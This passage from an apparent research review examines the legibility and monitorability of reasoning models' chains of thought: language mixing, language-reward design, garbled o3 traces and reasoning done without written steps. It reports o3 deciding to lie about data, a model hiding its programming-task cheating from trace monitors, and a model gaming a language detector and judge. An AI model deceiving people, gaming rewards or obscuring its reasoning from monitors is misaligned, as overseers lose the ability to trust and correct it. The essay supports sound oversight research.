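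- A short phrase is clearer or takes fewer tokens in English. "Undefined", for example, is one token in English, while the Chinese alternatives take two.
- The model uses an English technical term, such as "polynomial long division".
- It falls into a stock English phrase, such as "wait a minute".
- It gets stuck and changes language completely, often without solving the problem.

The first two are common among bilingual people and would bother few readers who know the field. The last is much more disruptive and tends to occur on harder problems, where a reader most needs to follow the argument.

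Models can also start mixing languages without undergoing reinforcement learning themselves. On the logic puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 had an average entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the model it was built from. It probably didn't learn this from mixed-language traces, because the DeepSeek team had removed them from the imitation data. Wang, Lange and colleagues suggest that the training data was mostly in English and Chinese, which would have made the model rely on those languages even when the question was in another.

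### Does mixing help the model?

When Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese version of MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85%. But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. The researchers think the model is stronger in Chinese on questions of this kind and switches to English out of habit.

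Wang, Lange and colleagues instead controlled which script models reasoned in. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, models did worst when they had to reason in the question's script. Forcing them to use the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters improved accuracy considerably. For Hindi, using the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms.

Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them, which is hard to explain if mixing itself improves reasoning. A simpler explanation that fits both studies is that models reason best in the languages they are strongest in for a given kind of problem, so switching helps or hurts depending on whether it moves them into or out of such a language. This might also explain why *Logic-RL*, an earlier study of a small model on logic puzzles, found that responses without mixing were more accurate.

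Blocking words is also an imprecise test, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the constraint itself may lower accuracy. In a more precise test, they changed the language at a single point in a trace and compared the outcomes with and without the change. At 76% of the 2,670 points they tested on the entrance-exam questions, the switch did not affect whether the answer was correct. It helped at 14% and hurt at 10%.

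Even these effects may have little to do with which language a word comes from. Qin and colleagues found that a chance choice between two English words, "unit" and "block", can also determine whether a model succeeds. A useful control would be to swap in a different word from the same language and measure how often the result changes.

Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations which language switches would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the entrance-exam questions. So some switches may be useful and predictable, but the gains were small and varied a lot between test sets.

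### Keeping the reader's language without losing accuracy

How much a language reward lowers accuracy depends partly on its design. Huang and colleagues based half the reward on the answer and half on the language, so a wrong answer reasoned in German earned as much as a right one reasoned in English. But a small reward can also lower accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses in the question's language, along with two more elaborate methods. The table shows averages over their five languages on MMATH.

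| Training | Accuracy (4B) | Steps in question's language (4B) | Accuracy (8B) | Steps in question's language (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21% | 83% | 25% | 89% |
| Then RL on answers only | 33% | 1% | 40% | 7% |
| Then RL with a language bonus | 27% | 93% | 32% | 98% |
| M-Thinker | 35% | 86% | 39% | 94% |
| Gradual switching | 33% | 98% | 38% | 98% |

The researchers' own method, gradual switching, almost eliminated this drawback. They first translated 30% of the lines in some English traces and trained the base model to imitate the result. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earned an extra 0.1 reward if enough of its steps were in the question's language, initially at least 10%. Whenever 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses met this target, the researchers raised it by 10 percentage points, up to 95%.

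The slow pace seems to matter. Replacing the moving target with a bonus proportional to the share of steps in the right language made the model switch languages sooner, but the model was less accurate throughout training. DeepSeek's reward is also proportional, but it only had to keep a model in a language, not move it into one it was weaker in.

Zhang and colleagues' method, M-Thinker, combines a strict language check with a judge model. A response gets −1 if a detection program finds any language other than the question's in the reasoning or the answer. If the response passes this check and its answer is correct, the reward is 1 plus a score between 0 and 1. The judge sets this score by comparing the response's intermediate results with those in one of the model's own English traces for the same problem.

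Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% language consistency. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues reran the method on their own models, they found low-quality reasoning that often contained Chinese and English words. In the example they print, the reasoning for a Thai question breaks into fragments of Thai, Chinese and English. They think the model used its stronger languages to score well with the judge, and added enough of the question's language to pass a detector that classifies the text only as a whole.

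A stricter count supports this. If a response must be correct and have at least 80% of its steps in the question's language, M-Thinker scores 38.2% and gradual switching 37.9%. Raising the requirement to 95% cuts M-Thinker's score to 22.9% but gradual switching's only to 34.3%. The developers of gradual switching made this comparison, and they trained their own model with a step-by-step measure like the one used in the test. Still, a program that supplies the reward is poor evidence of success, because the model has learned to satisfy that particular program.

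DeepSeek's word count would be harder to game in this way, because every foreign word lowers the score. But 200 German words in a meaningless order would still get a perfect score.

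## Garbled and compressed text in current models

A program that checks the language of a trace will accept any English text, including nonsense. OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the strangest known examples. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a trace in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes part of it as "synergy customizing illusions".

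Some words are far more common in o3's reasoning traces than in human writing. Comments on 1a3orn's essay *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026) cite word counts from the same research, in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text. At that ratio, a word that made up one in ten million words of web text would make up six in every thousand words of the traces. These words were more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in tests for scheming, so they are probably not a code for hiding misbehaviour.

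Later OpenAI models show similar patterns. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "illusions" and "marinade", which o3 also used often. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. Apollo found that these foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

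Other traces are terse but not strange. Researchers recovered some hidden traces from commercial models in 2026, and Willison (2026) quotes one in which GPT-5.5 plans the styling of a web page: "Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css." The trace reads like hurried notes, and a programmer could follow most of it.

Users of commercial models mostly see summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders can't easily check how typical such passages are. People also tend to share the oddest ones. 1a3orn at first guessed that the public examples were about the strangest one in a thousand, but withdrew the guess after another commenter pointed to the word counts. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the Apollo research, adds that the paper almost always prints randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones. The odd words are therefore common in o3's traces, but the counts don't show why they appear.

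### A fault in the server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the broadest survey of garbled traces, examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a perfectly coherent final response. Claude models' traces were more legible.

R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it, and some set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the writer nostalgebraist repeated Jose's main R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company. The test used 100 GPQA questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored the traces.

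| Measure | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new host, no trace scored above 5, and nostalgebraist saw none that deserved to be called illegible. Accuracy improved most on the questions where the original traces had been worst, with the share of wrong answers falling from 78% to 48%. Both hosts appeared to store the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the first host had configured the model wrongly.

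Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the judge had given bad scores to some legible but hard-to-follow reasoning. Part of the paper may still be right. When models had to answer from only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that they were making some use of the rest. Garbled text can help a model more than no text but less than plain English.

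The rerun covered only R1, but R1-Zero is more relevant because it was not trained on example traces before its training on answers. R1-Zero scored 4.59 in Jose's data, slightly worse than R1, but without a rerun we can't tell how much of that was due to the model itself.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether part of a trace helps a weaker model reach the answer, as described earlier. This test doesn't rely on selected examples or a judge's opinion of the prose. The weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had not been taught to write out their reasoning. After each cut in the trace, these models had up to 1,024 tokens to continue and answer. The traces came from 12 open models working on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests.

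The main score, "transfer utility", is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts. If a small model is right 20% of the time when it has less than half of the trace and 80% of the time when it has more, the trace scores about 50%. A trace with the answer in its first line would score higher, so the researchers repeated the ranking using only portions that came before the answer first appeared. The new ranking mostly agreed with the old one (average correlation 0.84).

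The table gives eight of the 12 models. In the last two columns, 1 is the most useful or the shortest.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
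| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest. That is true of the two GPT-OSS models but not the next two. The negative correlation between accuracy and usefulness mentioned earlier also looks weaker, at about −0.17, when calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks.

Length is a better predictor of how useful a trace is to the small models. Longer traces tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training for efficiency condenses the reasoning, as in GPT-OSS-120B, and removes steps that a strong model can do internally but a weak one needs written out. The most useful traces were long and repetitive, and often changed direction. A person might well prefer shorter traces, so usefulness to a small model is only one kind of legibility.

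A trace's usefulness does seem to matter for oversight, at least in maths. The researchers asked small models to judge whether a trace was correct, and measured their success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the judge misses wrong traces or flags correct ones. On problems that most of the 12 models failed, the small judges scored 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.80 on Kimi-K2's, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, usefulness didn't predict how well the judges did once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the small judges didn't know enough science.

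The main test is limited to problems that all of the large models answered correctly. These are probably the easier ones, but readers most need a legible trace on the hard ones. The test also leaves out the leading commercial models.

### Why answer rewards might produce such text

Useless text can survive because GRPO gives every token of a successful rollout the same credit. If a meaningless phrase is equally common in successful and failed rollouts, training on average neither encourages nor discourages it. If the phrase is more common in successful rollouts, training makes it more frequent, even if it contributed nothing to their success. For example, a phrase found in 30% of successful rollouts and 25% of all rollouts gets an upward push of 0.05 under Barzilai and colleagues' formula. This would explain why repetitions like "disclaim disclaim" persist in o3's traces, but not why the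 model first wrote them.

Pressure to keep traces short is a natural explanation for shorthand. Long traces cost money, so developers often penalise them, as DeepSeek did when training its V3.2 model. 1a3orn gave V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals, and found that its traces grew terser as they went on. The model dropped verbs, left out spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names.

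But the short names didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out. A model inventing an efficient code should have used fewer tokens. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes, which it had seen in pretraining.

The occasional Chinese in such traces also suggests that some errors come from human text. In one example, a model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters of the two phrases are pronounced alike, so people who type Chinese by sound easily confuse them. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

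These examples are good evidence against a new language but weaker evidence against length pressure. Leaving out "is" and "the" saves tokens, and a length penalty could have made the model favour the whole note-taking style, including its useless abbreviations. The shift that 1a3orn measured also happened within single traces, so it doesn't show whether V3.2 became terser during training. Length pressure explains o3's repetitions poorly, since they make a trace longer.

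The text may also drift because a model trained on final answers, unlike a person writing for others, isn't rewarded for being understood. Learned graders may not help much. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three reward models, including one that grades individual steps. Among correct traces, they found almost no relation between the scores and how useful the traces were to a weaker model.

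Lack of pressure alone doesn't produce drift, however. In the exact optimum described in the theory section, training leaves the balance between two equally successful styles unchanged. Something else has to shift that balance, such as chance early in training or a link between one style and success. The direction of drift could then differ between runs, and some models would stay readable without any effort from developers.

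Particular training recipes may also be at fault. In the comments on 1a3orn's essay, Schoen reports that o3's repetitive loops came almost entirely from safety training, which followed capability training and had the model imitate example traces. Before that stage, o3's traces had few such loops, though some of its words had gradually taken on new meanings. Both sides of the argument were surprised that the most notorious feature of o3's traces apparently came from training the traces themselves rather than from rewards for correct answers.

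### The dispute over the default

Schoen and 1a3orn agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither thinks models are inventing a language from nothing, and Schoen accepts that the final version of o3 is unusually bad and that easy fixes probably exist. They disagree about what will happen if developers do nothing.

Schoen believes that rewarding final answers shifts the meanings of words by default, and that this is enough to make a trace hard to monitor. Several of o3's terms changed meaning during its training for capability. Schoen also cites DeepSeek's trouble with R1-Zero's traces and the prover-verifier research by Kirchner and colleagues.

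1a3orn and nostalgebraist reply that o3 is the exception. According to nostalgebraist, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families are much closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and some probably had far more reinforcement learning. If a simple training recipe normally produced text like o3's, some other developer should have produced it by accident. Even R1-Zero, whose recipe was among the simplest, was easier to read than o3.

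Schoen answers that the other developers may have trained their models to write readable traces, so those traces aren't evidence either way. nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory untestable, because an illegible trace would support it and a legible one could always be attributed to hidden countermeasures. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the other side. When a later OpenAI model writes cleaner traces, 1a3orn can attribute the change to the company fixing a fault, and Schoen to training pressure on the traces.

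Controlled experiments are more informative than either reading of commercial models. The run by Kirchner and colleagues and the language experiments in the previous section show that answer rewards can make text less readable to its intended reader, which supports the claim that readability is at risk without some effort to preserve it. They don't show that such training normally produces vocabulary like o3's. Testing that would require training several base models on answer rewards alone, with no length penalty or example traces, and tracking how well people can follow the models' written reasoning.

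Being hard to read is different from being hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce how much a monitor could learn from traces, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. However, a reader may still be unable to follow a trace written in clipped but genuine English, as one commenter pointed out to 1a3orn.

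### Why companies are hard to compare

A new model often learns from an older model's traces before its own reinforcement learning begins, and it can inherit the older model's style. If one company's traces are readable and another's are garbled, the difference may therefore not come from their own reinforcement learning. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces before their reinforcement learning. If so, "marinade" appearing in both o3 and GPT-5 should count only once as evidence that answer rewards produce odd words.

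Models can also inherit readable reasoning from earlier models. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalised its models' traces until Claude 4.5. It then stopped, but the newer models still began by imitating traces from the older ones. Anthropic also accidentally sent some traces from several recent Claude models to the grader. The readable English in these models' traces is therefore weak evidence of how answer rewards would affect a model without this history.

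OpenAI has had similar accidents. After some of its models' traces reached a grader during reinforcement learning, the company investigated and concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be large. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Training pressure on traces could make them look better or worse. Schoen had not expected safety training to add loops to o3's traces. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and the model still cheated but its traces barely hinted at it.

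### Reasoning that is never written down

Better training may repair a garbled or compressed trace, which still contains text, but it cannot repair a step that the model never wrote. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative, in some cases by compressing them. Further training to preserve information about the models' output substantially restored a monitor's ability to predict the models' behaviour.

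Models are getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that this ability improved when the base model was better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its reasoning trace contains.

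The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

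Part of that jump may come from how Astra is built. An ordinary model can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so it carries out long calculations by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", passing its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. The model can then do more of the calculation internally.

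OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. It is less clear how much a factor of two matters, since the AISI figures suggest that a model can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

Unreadable text and unwritten reasoning have different causes and need different tests. A trace in perfect English that skips every difficult step would get full marks for legibility, but a test of sufficiency might catch the gaps. Answer rewards can encourage models to skip steps, as they seem to have done on Yu and colleagues' matrix puzzles, where the trace shrank to a list of operations. But answer rewards can have this effect only if the model can solve the problem without writing those steps, an ability that seems to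 come largely from pretraining and architecture.
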